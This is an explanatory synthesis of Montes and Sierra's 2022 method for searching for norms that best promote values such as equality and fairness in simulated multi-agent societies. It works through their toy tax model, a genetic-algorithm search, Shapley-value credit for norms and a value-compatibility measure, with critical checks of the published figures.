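# Synthesis of optimally value-aligned normative systems (Montes and Sierra, 2022)

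## How norms for software agents came to be judged by values (before 2022)

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) describes a way to find the rules under which a society of software agents best promotes a chosen value, such as equality. A program simulates the society under many candidate sets of rules, grades the society's final state under each, and keeps the set with the highest grade. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, both of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC), also provide measures of what each rule in that set contributes and how far values conflict under the same rules. Their method joins two lines of research. The first, from the early 1990s, concerns rules that keep agents from interfering with each other. The second took shape in the late 2010s, when researchers began to choose rules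 based on the moral values those rules promote.

### Multi-agent systems and their norms

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. At least some of them are programs, and others may be people. Examples include robots in one warehouse and trading programs on one online market. Each agent pursues its own goals, and how well it achieves them depends on what the others do.

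Researchers in this field use the word "norm" for both conventions and prescriptions. A convention is a habit that spreads through a population without any authority deciding on it, for instance because agents imitate their neighbours. A prescription is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a designer or central authority imposes. Montes (2023) notes in her doctoral thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, that conventions are usually stored in the agents' own data structures, while prescriptions are stored outside the agents, who can generally read them and reason about them. From here on, "norm" means a prescription.

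A designer can enforce a norm by regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, as when an auction site discards every late bid. The designer can instead leave the action possible and attach a sanction, such as a parking fine. Drivers can then break the rule, and some get away with it. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of sanctioning, in which detection is certain. This is convenient for modelling but slightly imprecise, since an agent that is certain to be fined can still decide that the offence is worth the fine.

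### Social laws: norms against collisions

The first people to design norms for software agents wanted to prevent accidents. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, consider mobile robots that share a space and have different programmers. A single programmer could script every robot, but would have to rewrite the scripts whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate each time two of them meet, but in a crowd they would spend most of their time negotiating. A "social law" is a compromise between these approaches, a rule that every robot follows. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they can't collide head-on and don't need to negotiate.

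Such a law can make trips much longer if it leaves robots little freedom. On a grid of n by n squares, robots that cannot sense each other can avoid collisions by all following one fixed snaking route through every square, but a robot may then need about n² steps to reach an adjacent square. Shoham and Tennenholtz give a subtler law for robots that can see the adjacent squares and are few for the size of the grid. It uses one-way lanes and first-come-first-served junctions, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n.

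In their general definition, a social law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which it is forbidden. A good law lets every agent move between any two designated states, whatever the other agents lawfully do. It must forbid enough to keep agents from wrecking one another's plans while still leaving each agent useful moves. Finding a good law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

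Moral values play no part in any of this. A law succeeds if the agents can reach their goals, whatever the goals are. Later researchers improved the methods but kept that standard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, used minimality and simplicity to choose among laws that would all work. In 2013 Morales and colleagues built a system called IRON for settings where agents come and go and the designer cannot settle the norms in advance. As Montes describes it, IRON monitors the agents as they run and, when it detects a conflict, adds the restriction that would have prevented it. Tennenholtz (1998) had earlier pointed out that the theory assumed agents obey the designer's law, although it might be irrational for agents built by different people to follow some laws.

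### Why put values into the norms

Much research builds values into the agents themselves, which then choose plans and actions according to the values these promote. This makes an agent's choices easy to explain, but whoever installs the values needs full access to its inner workings. The host of an online marketplace lacks that access, because the trading agents come from outside developers, who need not reveal their code, let alone change it. The host does control the rules of the marketplace, so Montes and Sierra place the values there. The drawback is that a norm can block or penalise a harmful act but doesn't change the agent's aims.

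This moves the difficulty to a new place. Somebody now has to establish which norms promote which values.

### Support for values as an input

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) describe a method for choosing norms based partly on the values they support. They knew of no earlier work that considered these values. The decision-maker starts with a list of candidate norms, some of which contradict or duplicate each other, and supplies a support function that gives each norm a number between −1 and 1 for each value. At an airport border, permission to cross freely gets 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and a duty to register one's passport gets the reverse. Society ranks the values, and the method turns the ranking into weights. It then searches for the compatible subset of norms with the highest weighted support, while also considering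 what the norms cost and how many of the other candidates they cover. Standard optimisation software handled 5,000 candidate norms in a median time of under four minutes.

Two years later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, dropped the numbers, arguing that people find them hard to state reliably. The decision-maker says only which values each norm promotes. A norm that promotes the top-ranked value outranks any number of norms that promote only lesser ones. They return to the airport example to show why this is needed. Society prefers free movement to safety, so the two values have weights 2 and 1. Free crossing scores 2, but three compatible border checks score 1 each, 3 in total, so the 2018 method picks the checks, against society's stated preference.

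The example leaves out the negative numbers, which weakens it. The support figures in the 2018 border example imply that free crossing also loses 1 for harming safety, and that each check loses 2 for harming free movement. Free crossing then totals 1 and the checks total −3, so free crossing scores higher. The bias does arise, but only when norms promote a lesser value without doing much harm to a greater one.

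With or without numbers, these methods assume the link between a norm and a value. Someone states that passport checks promote safety, for example, and the method does not test this claim. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) makes the related complaint that support functions of this kind are common but rarely given a mathematical form. Montes and Sierra call the approach implicitly deontological, meaning that a norm supports a value in itself, apart from its results. That label goes a bit far, because whoever specifies the support function may well have thought hard about results, even though the method does not require it.

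### The 2019 model: judging norms by their consequences

The 2023 paper singles out one exception, a model by Sierra and four colleagues at the Barcelona institute. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a workshop in 2019, calculates a norm's support for a value from what happens once the norm is in force.

They describe the world as sets of states, actions and transitions. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that when somebody performs action a in state s, the world moves to state s′. A norm changes the transitions. For example, if a person has x euros and there are no taxes, the action "salary received" leads to a state in which the person has x + salary. Under a norm that imposes a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state in which the person has x + 0.8 · salary.

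Sierra and colleagues represent a value as an agent's preferences between states. For an agent α and a value v, the function Prf(s, s′) gives a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if α, going by v alone, prefers s′ to s, negative if α prefers s, and zero if α is indifferent. Somebody who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay, and would ignore whether engineers earn more than €40,000. Each agent has its own preferences, so two agents who both value equality can grade the same move differently. The model allows averaging over agents or values, but Sierra and colleagues leave open how best to combine them.

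A path is a chain of transitions, each of which starts where the one before it ended. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all transitions on all paths that are possible under the norm. There are usually far too many paths to list, so the practical version draws x random paths of l transitions each:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition in the sample) / (x · l)

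A positive result means the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which serves the value better.

Sierra and colleagues test this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The norms are three tax regimes. The first has no tax, the second is incremental and takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and the third takes a third of every gain. In the strictest reading of equality, the inequality of a state is the gap between the players' accumulated gains divided by the larger gain, and the preference for a move is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it.

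If both players cooperate in the first round and one defects in the second, their holdings without taxes go from (6, 6) to (6, 15), inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, and the preference is −0.60. Under the flat tax, holdings go from (4, 4) to (4, 10), and the preference is still −0.60 because the tax reduces both players' holdings by the same proportion. Under the incremental tax, they go from (3, 3) to (3, 7), and the preference is −0.57. The published results, from 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds, follow this pattern. Whenever one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random, the incremental tax aligns best with strict equality, and the flat tax does no better than no tax. When both choose at random, no regime is clearly better aligned than the others.

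The ranking depends on whose idea of equality is used. One of the four preference functions in the paper depends only on the agent's own gain. For an agent with that preference who always cooperates against a random opponent, no tax ranks first and the incremental tax ranks last.

Sierra and colleagues concede that their formula treats all transitions as equally likely, although real ones are not. A bigger weakness for a theory of norms is that the taxes in the paper's example change the players' payoffs but not how they choose, even though the paper describes norms as incentives that influence behaviour. The evaluation would therefore leave out any defections that a tax prevented by making defection unattractive.

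### From measuring alignment to searching for norms

The 2019 paper closes with several questions, including which subset of a given set of norms has the best alignment for a group. Montes and Sierra reached this question in two steps.

*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) leaves the norms unchanged and studies the agents' strategies. It adapts the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone, by replacing payoff with alignment. An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own alignment with the value it cares about by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Different agents may care about different values.

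They return to the same prisoner's dilemma, this time without taxes, and let each player cooperate with some fixed probability in every round. The first player cares about personal gain and the second about equality, which scores 1 when both hold the same wealth and −1 when one of them holds everything. The only equilibrium is that both always defect. Defection is the first player's best strategy whatever the other does, and the second player can then keep wealth equal only by defecting too. If both always cooperated, the first player's alignment would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 and the second player's would stay at 1. But this measure of equality gives two rich players the same score as two poor ones, so the second player has no reason to help the first escape mutual defection.

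The 2020 paper lists the synthesis of optimally aligned norms as future work. The second step, a conference paper titled *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), took this up. Serramia and colleagues had picked the best subset of finished norms. In the 2021 paper, the designer fixes only the kind of each norm and leaves its quantities open, such as the size of a parking fine. An algorithm then searches for the quantities that give the highest alignment in a simulated society, using the 2019 measure. The norms are therefore ready before the real system starts, as with the social laws of 1995. The agents also cannot choose whether to follow them, so the old assumption of obedience largely remains.

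In their worked example, a toy tax system, Montes and Sierra depart from the 2019 model in two ways. First, they grade only the final state of each simulated run and ignore the transitions before it. This changes little for a preference that subtracts one state's inequality from another's, as in the tax comparison above, because the intermediate states cancel out when the differences along a path are summed. Second, and more significantly in their view, they replace the individual agents' preferences with those of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority that can see everyone's wealth, who grades the society as a whole. They present this as a choice made for the example and say the search would work equally well with averaged individual preferences.

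## The 2022 method: searching for the norms that best promote a value

The search program has to score every candidate set of norms, so it needs a value such as equality written as a formula. Montes and Sierra base that formula on a theory of what values are.

### From a value to a score

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the theory in 1992. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs that refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people. Values hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern particular ones. Montes and Sierra conclude that a value has to become a concrete goal before anyone can check whether a society lives up to it. For example, equality might mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting the chores evenly in a household.

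The system's designer states this goal without input from the agents. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, do something similar for a city's water supply, turning sustainability into a target for yearly consumption per person. Unlike Montes and Sierra, they also distinguish the goals a policy should serve regardless of what individuals think from the goals particular stakeholders want. Montes and Sierra leave out Schwartz's claim that people rank their values and trade them off, so the designer has to decide separately how to combine several values.

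The designer writes the goal as a semantics function, f_v, which gives every possible state of the society a grade from −1 to 1. A grade near −1 means the state strongly opposes value v, 0 means it is neutral, and a grade near 1 means it strongly promotes v. When there are several values, another function combines their grades into one.

The alignment of a normative system N with the value v is the grade that the society can expect to end up with under N:

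Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state of a random path under N)]

Here E stands for the expected value, and a path is one possible history of the society, as in the 2019 model. In practice a program simulates many histories of the same length and averages their final grades. The relative alignment of two normative systems is the first one's alignment minus the second's. The search problem is then to find

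N* = argmax Algn(N, v),

the normative system with the highest alignment among all those the designer allows.

This measure captures the level a society reaches, whereas the 2019 measure captured improvement. A fairly equal society that never changes would have scored zero in the 2019 tax comparison, but it gets a positive score here. Montes and Sierra now grade the society as a whole in their general definition, which they had done only for their example in 2021. They also allow designers to grade every state the society passes through and take the average or the minimum.

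### The toy tax system

The method has four steps. The designer lists the variables that describe the society, then writes the norms and sets the range of each adjustable quantity, then writes a semantics function for each value, and finally picks a search algorithm and runs it once per value. Montes and Sierra demonstrate the steps on a model that they say does not reliably represent real tax policy.

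The society has 200 agents, each with a starting wealth drawn at random between 0 and 100. In every round the program ranks them by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). Agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the program pays all of it back to the agents. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to skip the tax but still receive repayments.

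Four parametric norms govern each round:

- The first sets a tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' current wealth.
- The second sets the share of the fund that goes to each group, whose members split it equally. The five shares must add up to 100%.
- The third sets the probability of catching an evader in any one round. Montes and Sierra cap it at 50% to reflect the difficulty of enforcement.
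- The fourth sets the fine, a fraction between 0 and 1 that a detected evader pays on top of the tax it owed. No agent can lose more than it has.

That makes 12 numbers to choose. The repayment shares all belong to one norm because they must add up to 100%. Montes and Sierra recommend this grouping whenever a constraint links several parameters.

Nobody in this society earns a wage, so taxes never discourage work. Wealth grows only while it sits in the common fund, which means that taxing people makes the society richer. Catching evaders costs nothing.

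The formula for equality uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

The Gini index is the sum of the wealth differences between all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2 × (number of agents)² × (average wealth). If there are only two agents, with 20 and 80, the differences add up to 120 and the divisor is 2 × 4 × 50 = 400, so the Gini index is 0.30 and equality is 0.40. A 50% tax leaves them with 10 and 40 and puts 50 in the fund, which grows to 52.5. Equal repayments of 26.25 bring them to 36.25 and 66.25. The Gini index falls to about 0.146, and equality rises to about 0.71. A second round would raise equality to about 0.86, because each round halves the gap between the agents.

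Fairness, in this model, means that tax evaders end up poor:

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

If all ten evaders finish in group 1, fairness is 1. If none do, it is −1.

The equality and fairness scores have the same range but very different starting values. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about a third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33 before anyone pays tax. Evaders distributed evenly across the five groups give a fairness score of −0.6. A final score of 0.9 is therefore a much larger increase for fairness than for equality.

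Montes and Sierra combine the two values by multiplying their scores, and make the result negative if both scores are negative. This sets a high standard, since two scores of 0.81 give only 0.66. When just one score is negative, improving the other lowers the combined score. With fairness at −0.5, for example, raising equality from 0.2 to 1 lowers the combined score from −0.1 to −0.5. This doesn't affect a solution in which both scores are positive, but it could steer the search away from one.

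### The genetic algorithm

No convenient formula links the 12 parameters to the alignment, so Montes and Sierra can't calculate which small change would help most. They use a genetic algorithm, which only requires comparing scores. It starts with 100 random normative systems and simulates 500 histories of ten rounds under each. It chooses each of two parents by drawing two systems at random and taking the better one. It then mixes the parents' parameters, so that a child's tax rates lie between its parents' rates or slightly beyond them. Once there are enough children, they replace the old population, except that the five best old systems take the places of the five worst new ones.

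The algorithm repeats this for at most 500 rounds of breeding. It stops earlier if the best system hasn't changed for 50 rounds, or if it finds a system with an alignment above 0.9. For a model with four norms, a full search would simulate about 25 million histories. Montes and Sierra expect the amount of computation to rise with the size of the society, but leave the rate of increase to future work. Adding a norm means running the whole search again, which Montes later called a major limitation.

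### What the search found

The search produced one normative system for each value and one for the combination. The five percentages in each cell are listed from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
| Repayment shares | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
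| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The solution for equality is close to a flat tax with equal repayments, as in the two-agent case above. The rich pay more because they own more, and everyone gets back a similar amount. If all 200 agents obeyed, a flat 27% tax with equal repayments would shrink every wealth gap to about 4% of its original size in ten rounds, for an equality score of about 0.97.

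Montes and Sierra explain the moderate rates as a compromise, in which enough money moves from rich to poor to narrow the distribution but not so much that they swap places. Such a swap can happen when rates differ sharply between groups, but under a flat tax with equal repayments, a poorer taxpayer never overtakes a richer one, whatever the rate. Evasion is a more likely reason. Higher taxes enlarge the fund, and evaders draw on it too, so those who escape detection pull further ahead of everyone else.

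For fairness, an alignment of 0.93 means that, on average, between nine and ten of the ten evaders finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra note that detection and fines are no harsher in the fairness solution than in the equality solution. They suggest that the norms work by moving money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, to the middle, where most agents obey.

This can't be the whole explanation, because evaders pay no tax, however high the rate, unless the authorities catch them. In the two richest groups, the tax and the fine together exceed everything an evader owns, so an evader caught there loses everything. The fine looks moderate in the table only because the tax accounts for most of that loss. With a 45% chance of detection per round, almost every evader gets caught at least once in ten rounds. A ruined evader then falls into group 1 and has little chance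 of climbing out. Group 1 receives 2% of the fund, while group 3 receives 42%.

The combined solution relies on the same trap. Almost no money flows into or out of group 1, and evaders from any other group lose everything or nearly everything if caught. Heavy taxes on groups 2 to 5 also narrow the gaps among those who pay. Montes and Sierra found this solution the hardest of the three to interpret, but they too point to the high fine, which punishes evaders without taking money from anyone else.

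### Whether the solutions are optimal

The norms the search finds may not be optimal. A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and this one stops once its score passes 0.9. The equality and fairness searches stopped this way, at 0.95 and 0.93, and might have found better solutions had they continued. The fairness result suggests as much. Detection costs nothing in the model, so one would expect the maximum detection rate and the maximum fine to punish evaders at least as well, yet the search returned 45% and 56%. The combined search never reached 0.9, so it must have run until it stopped improving or ran out of rounds. Its lower score is therefore better evidence of what the algorithm could achieve.

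In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) applied algorithms that pursue several values at once to an adapted version of the tax model. They report a solution with 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality, which gives a product of about 0.69, slightly above Montes and Sierra's 0.66. But the detection rate they print for this solution is 92%, far over the 50% cap, and the repayment shares add up to 276%. They also vary the number of evaders at random. Because of these differences, the scores aren't directly comparable, and the higher one doesn't show that Montes and Sierra missed a better solution within their own rules.

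Random error is a smaller problem. Each alignment is an average over 500 simulated histories, and since scores lie between −1 and 1, its standard error is at most about 0.045. For the fairness solution it is probably closer to 0.005, since nearly all the histories must end with nine or ten evaders in the poorest group. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's alignment, but with errors this small the effect should be slight.

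The length of the simulation matters more. A flat 10% tax would take 30 rounds to narrow the gaps as much as a 27% tax does in 10. A designer who looks only at round 10 will therefore prefer the higher tax, even if the society has plenty of time.

Montes and Sierra open their abstract with the goal of systems that "provably abide by our human values". Noriega and Plaza, who work at the same institute, discuss the similar phrase "provably aligned", which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They read it as a call for an objective way to measure how consistent a system's behaviour is with given values, rather than for a logical proof. The 2022 method fits that reading, because anyone can rerun the simulation and check the score once the designer has fixed the model and the formulas.

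### Whether the scores capture the values

An objective score is only as good as its formula, and in 2021 Montes and Sierra called their formulas proxies for the values. Under the equality solution, most evaders become the richest members of society. The Gini index doesn't reflect this because it depends on how much each person has, not on how they got it. In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra acknowledged that enriching some evaders clashes with their own sense of a fair tax code.

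The fairness solution has the opposite fault. It puts evaders in the poorest group but leaves many law-abiding agents poor as well, most of them in the lower half of the wealth range. This is partly because of how the groups are defined. The poorest group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 law-abiding agents are in the group that receives 2% of the fund. The fairness score does not take into account how poor those agents are.

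Even a familiar value like equality can be measured with very different formulas. In a later example, Montes has two agents, Alice and Bob, compete for fishing spots. Alice measures equality with the Gini formula above. She believes that Bob divides the smaller payoff by the larger, doubles the result and subtracts 1. Under a rule that gives a spot to whoever reaches it first, equality scores 0.76 on her measure and −0.15 on the measure she attributes to Bob. Different beliefs about the payoffs may explain part of the gap, but the formulas alone can produce a gap just as large. For the two agents with 20 and 80, Alice's formula gives 0.40 and Bob's gives −0.50. The Gini index for two people without debts never exceeds 0.5, so Alice's score can't fall below zero even if one of them has everything.

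Montes and Sierra want designers to examine the solution, revise the norms or the formulas if something looks wrong, and search again until they are satisfied. This is a reasonable way to handle a bad proxy, provided that somebody notices the problem. In the tax model, a plot of everyone's final wealth, with the evaders marked in red, makes the problem obvious. A larger system might have no such plot, and the designer would have to know what to look for.

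### Agents that never change their behaviour

The agents in the tax model make no decisions. Evaders try to evade in every round, no matter how often they have lost everything, and the others keep paying even when the rate is 79%. Fines can therefore take evaders' money but can't deter evasion, even though deterrence is one of the main reasons for having fines. High taxes can't lead an honest agent to start cheating either.

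Montes and Sierra left out decision-making to keep the example simple, but the general method does not depend on that simplification. A designer could simulate agents that weigh the fine against the tax and run the same search. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agent types in the society.

That expectation creates a difficulty for a host that can't see inside the agents on its platform, which is the case Montes and Sierra have in mind. The host doesn't need access to the agents' code, but to simulate them it still has to predict how they will respond to each candidate set of norms. If its model of their behaviour is wrong, norms that score well in the simulation may do badly on the real platform.

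## The 2022 analysis: what each norm contributes and where values conflict

The search returns only twelve numbers and a score. Montes and Sierra add two measures, one for how much each norm contributes to the score and one for how the norms affect other values. They want designers to consult both before accepting a solution.

### The Shapley value of a norm

Norms work together, so it is hard to credit them separately. Fines achieve nothing if nobody detects the evaders, so a designer who tested fines alone would call them useless, but might give them all the credit if removing them from a complete system made its score collapse. In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Montes and Sierra apply it to norms. The resulting number, called a Shapley value, expresses a norm's share of the credit and has nothing to do with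 moral values.

Suppose the four tax norms come into force one after another, and someone records how much the alignment changes as each arrives. There are 24 possible orders. A norm's Shapley value is the average change at its arrival over all of them. Grouping together the orders in which the same norms come first gives the formula

φᵢ(v) = Σ w(S) × [Algn(S with i, v) − Algn(S, v)]

The sum runs over every set S of norms that doesn't include norm i. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the norms in S precede i. For n norms it equals |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the number of norms in S. With four norms, the weights are:

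| Norms already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such sets | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

A norm can be added first, second, third or last, and its contribution in each position has a weight of one quarter. The calculation needs the alignment of all 16 combinations of present and absent norms. With 20 norms, there would be over a million combinations, each with its own batch of simulations.

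### What it means to remove a norm

A simulation can't run without a tax rate, so Montes and Sierra "remove" the tax norm by giving it a neutral setting. They take such settings from a baseline, a normative system under which the initial state never changes in any possible history. For the tax model, they choose the baseline by hand: no taxes, a 20% repayment share for each group, no detection and no fines. The fund therefore stays empty and nobody's wealth changes.

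The baseline's alignment is then the grade of the initial state. The printed figures, 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness, are close to the hand-calculated 0.33 and −0.6. For the two values combined, multiplying the two alignments gives −0.20, and the printed figure is −0.22.

Many baselines meet the requirement that nothing changes, however, because without taxes there is nothing to repay and the repayment shares can be anything. The choice of shares still affects the Shapley values. For the two agents with 20 and 80, a 50% tax with equal repayments raises equality from 0.40 to 0.71. If the baseline also has equal repayment shares, the tax's Shapley value is the whole gain of 0.31 and the repayment norm's is zero. If the baseline instead gives 20% of the fund to the poorer agent and 80% to the richer one, neither the tax alone nor the change in repayment shares alone affects inequality.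 Only the two together produce the gain, so each norm's Shapley value is about 0.15.

Montes and Sierra acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find a baseline. Montes later conceded in her thesis that it had not been clear how to formalise adding and withdrawing norms in this framework.

### Four propositions

Proposition 1 states that the Shapley values of all the norms add up to the alignment gained over the baseline. If the norms are added one at a time in the order taxes, detection, repayments, fines, the first change in alignment is the alignment with taxes minus that of the baseline. The second is the alignment with taxes and detection minus the alignment with taxes alone. When the four changes are added, the intermediate alignments cancel, leaving the final alignment minus the baseline's. Every order gives this same total, so the Shapley values, which average each norm's changes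 over all orders, also add up to it.

In ordinary team games, a team with no members earns zero, and the Shapley values divide everything the full team earns. A society without norms usually has a non-zero alignment, so here the Shapley values divide only the improvement over that baseline. Montes and Sierra considered looking for a baseline with zero alignment instead. They don't know whether one always exists, and its parameters would be hard to interpret because they would describe just enough regulation to make the society morally neutral.

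Proposition 2 concerns null norms, which leave the alignment unchanged when added to any combination of the others. A null norm has a Shapley value of zero, because the value is an average of the changes in alignment the norm causes, and these are all zero. A norm with a Shapley value of zero isn't always null, since it may help in some combinations and harm in others. It must be null if the normative system is monotone, meaning that adding norms to any combination never lowers the alignment. None of the changes can then be negative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero.

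According to Proposition 3, symmetric norms have equal Shapley values. Two norms, A and B, are symmetric if adding either one to any combination that contains neither gives the same alignment. The proof pairs each order of adding the norms with the order in which A and B have swapped places. If A comes before B in the original order, B joins the same predecessors in the swapped order, and by symmetry the change in alignment is the same. If A comes after B, it joins a combination that contains B, while in the swapped order B joins the same combination with A in place of B. These two combinations have equal alignment by symmetry, and both additions produce the same set of norms, so the change is again the same. A's changes over all the orders therefore match B's one for one.

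By Proposition 4, checking every addition of a single norm is enough to test whether a system is monotone. Any set of norms can be built from any of its subsets by adding norms one at a time, so if no single addition lowers the alignment, adding several can't either. With four norms, this takes 32 comparisons instead of 65.

Montes and Sierra set aside one further property, additivity. If a designer scored a normative system by adding its equality and fairness scores, each norm's Shapley value for the total would be the sum of its Shapley values for the two scores. Montes and Sierra multiply the scores instead, so additivity doesn't help there. It still matters to the case for using Shapley values, because without it other ways of dividing the credit would also satisfy the remaining properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which deals with crediting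 a model's prediction to its input features, restates the classical result that only Shapley values satisfy all four properties: they divide the full gain, give symmetric members equal shares, give null members nothing, and are additive.

### Testing the published Shapley values

The table gives the Shapley values that Montes and Sierra report for each of their three solutions, with respect to the goal they optimised it for. The last two rows test Proposition 1.

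| | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Repayment shares | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the four | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The figures in the first two columns add up correctly. Those in the third fall short by 0.05, although the paper's appendix gives their sum as 0.88. Rounding can't explain the gap, since it could change the sum of four figures by at most 0.02. Montes reprinted the same figures in the thesis.

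The equality column seems to show that taxes contribute nearly all of the equality and repayments hardly any, but collecting a tax can leave the Gini index unchanged. The index divides the gaps between people's wealth by average wealth. For the two agents, the 50% tax halves both the gap and the average, so the index stays at 0.30 and falls only when the repayments raise the average again. Montes and Sierra explained the pattern in the column most fully in 2021. They argued that equal repayments raise everyone's wealth by the same amount and leave the gaps unchanged, so inequality must already have fallen when the taxes were collected. This is true of the gaps but not of the Gini index.

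The tax rates in the equality solution aren't perfectly flat, so collecting the tax itself reduces inequality slightly. A rough calculation can assume that every agent starts with the average initial wealth of its group (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and that no one evades. In the first round, collecting the taxes then lowers the Gini index from 0.320 to 0.315, and the equal repayments lower it further to 0.220.

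Repayments score only 0.03 because the baseline already repays everyone equally. Adding the tax norm therefore also introduces equal repayment, and the tax's score includes the effect of both. The repayment score measures only the effect of replacing five equal shares with the solution's shares of 20, 22, 19, 26 and 13%.

How to interpret the other columns depends on whether a fine is a fraction of the tax owed or of the evader's wealth, which the paper does not specify. The printed figures fit a fraction of the tax. If fines took a share of wealth, detection and fines would ruin nearly every evader even with no taxes, and the tax norm could hardly have a positive fairness value, yet the paper reports 0.19.

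If the fine is a surcharge on the tax, the other norms have no effect without taxes. In half of the orders, detection is added before taxes and contributes nothing, so its overall average of 0.46 for fairness comes entirely from the other half, where it averages 0.92. Fines also need detection, and both taxes and detection come before them in only a third of the orders. Over that third, fines raise fairness by 1.26 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Fines therefore matter a great deal once evaders are being caught, although Montes and Sierra concluded in 2021, from nearly the same figures, that they mattered less than detection and repayments.

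The same reasoning explains why taxes contribute zero on average under the combined goal, a result that surprised Montes and Sierra. Removing taxes from the complete solution keeps the society in its initial state, and alignment drops from 0.66 to −0.22. The tax norm therefore raises alignment by 0.88 when it is added last. For its average to be zero, it must lower alignment considerably when it is added earlier. This can happen if nobody catches evaders, who then pay nothing, collect repayments and climb out of the poorest group. Fairness falls towards −1 while equality stays positive, so their product becomes more negative.

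Montes and Sierra don't claim that this zero makes the tax norm null. They ran the test from Proposition 4 and found that only the equality solution is monotone. The weakness of their procedure is that it compares simulated averages with no margin for random error. In 14 of the 32 steps, such as adding fines without detection, the true change is zero, so two independent simulations would show a false drop about half the time. But the other solutions are surely not monotone, since taxes without enforcement lower both fairness and the combined score.

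For the equality solution, Montes and Sierra conclude that every norm except taxation is null or close to it. Proposition 2 covers only norms with a Shapley value of exactly zero, but it has an approximate version. In a monotone system, removing a norm from the complete set lowers alignment by at most four times the norm's Shapley value, because the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/4 to what the norm contributes when added last. Removing the fine would therefore lower alignment by at most about 0.04. The conclusion is less convincing for detection, whose Shapley value of 0.07 corresponds to an average gain of 0.14 once taxes are in place.

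Montes and Sierra also considered whether monotonicity could speed up the search by letting the designer start at the baseline and optimise one parameter at a time. The designer would have to know in advance that the best solution is monotone, and two of the three solutions they found are not monotone.

### How compatible the values are

Montes and Sierra also define compatibility, which compares values under a single normative system, whereas Shapley values compare norms under a single value. A set of values is compatible to degree d under a system if the system's alignment with every value in the set is at least d. The highest such d is the lowest of these alignments, so if a system's alignment is 0.9 with one value and 0.2 with another, the two values are compatible to degree 0.2 at most.

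Both measures are now in a software toolbox from VALAWAI, a project on value-aware AI. The European Innovation Council lists the project as EU-funded and coordinated by CSIC, the Spanish research council. The toolbox's *Shapley calculator* keeps the 2022 formula and baseline rule. However, the documentation for its *Value compatibility calculator* has the inequality the wrong way round and defines the degree of compatibility as the highest alignment. By that definition, neglecting one value entirely would not lower the compatibility.

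The next table shows how each solution scores on every goal. The last row gives a fourth solution, found by searching for the highest possible compatibility.

| Solution optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

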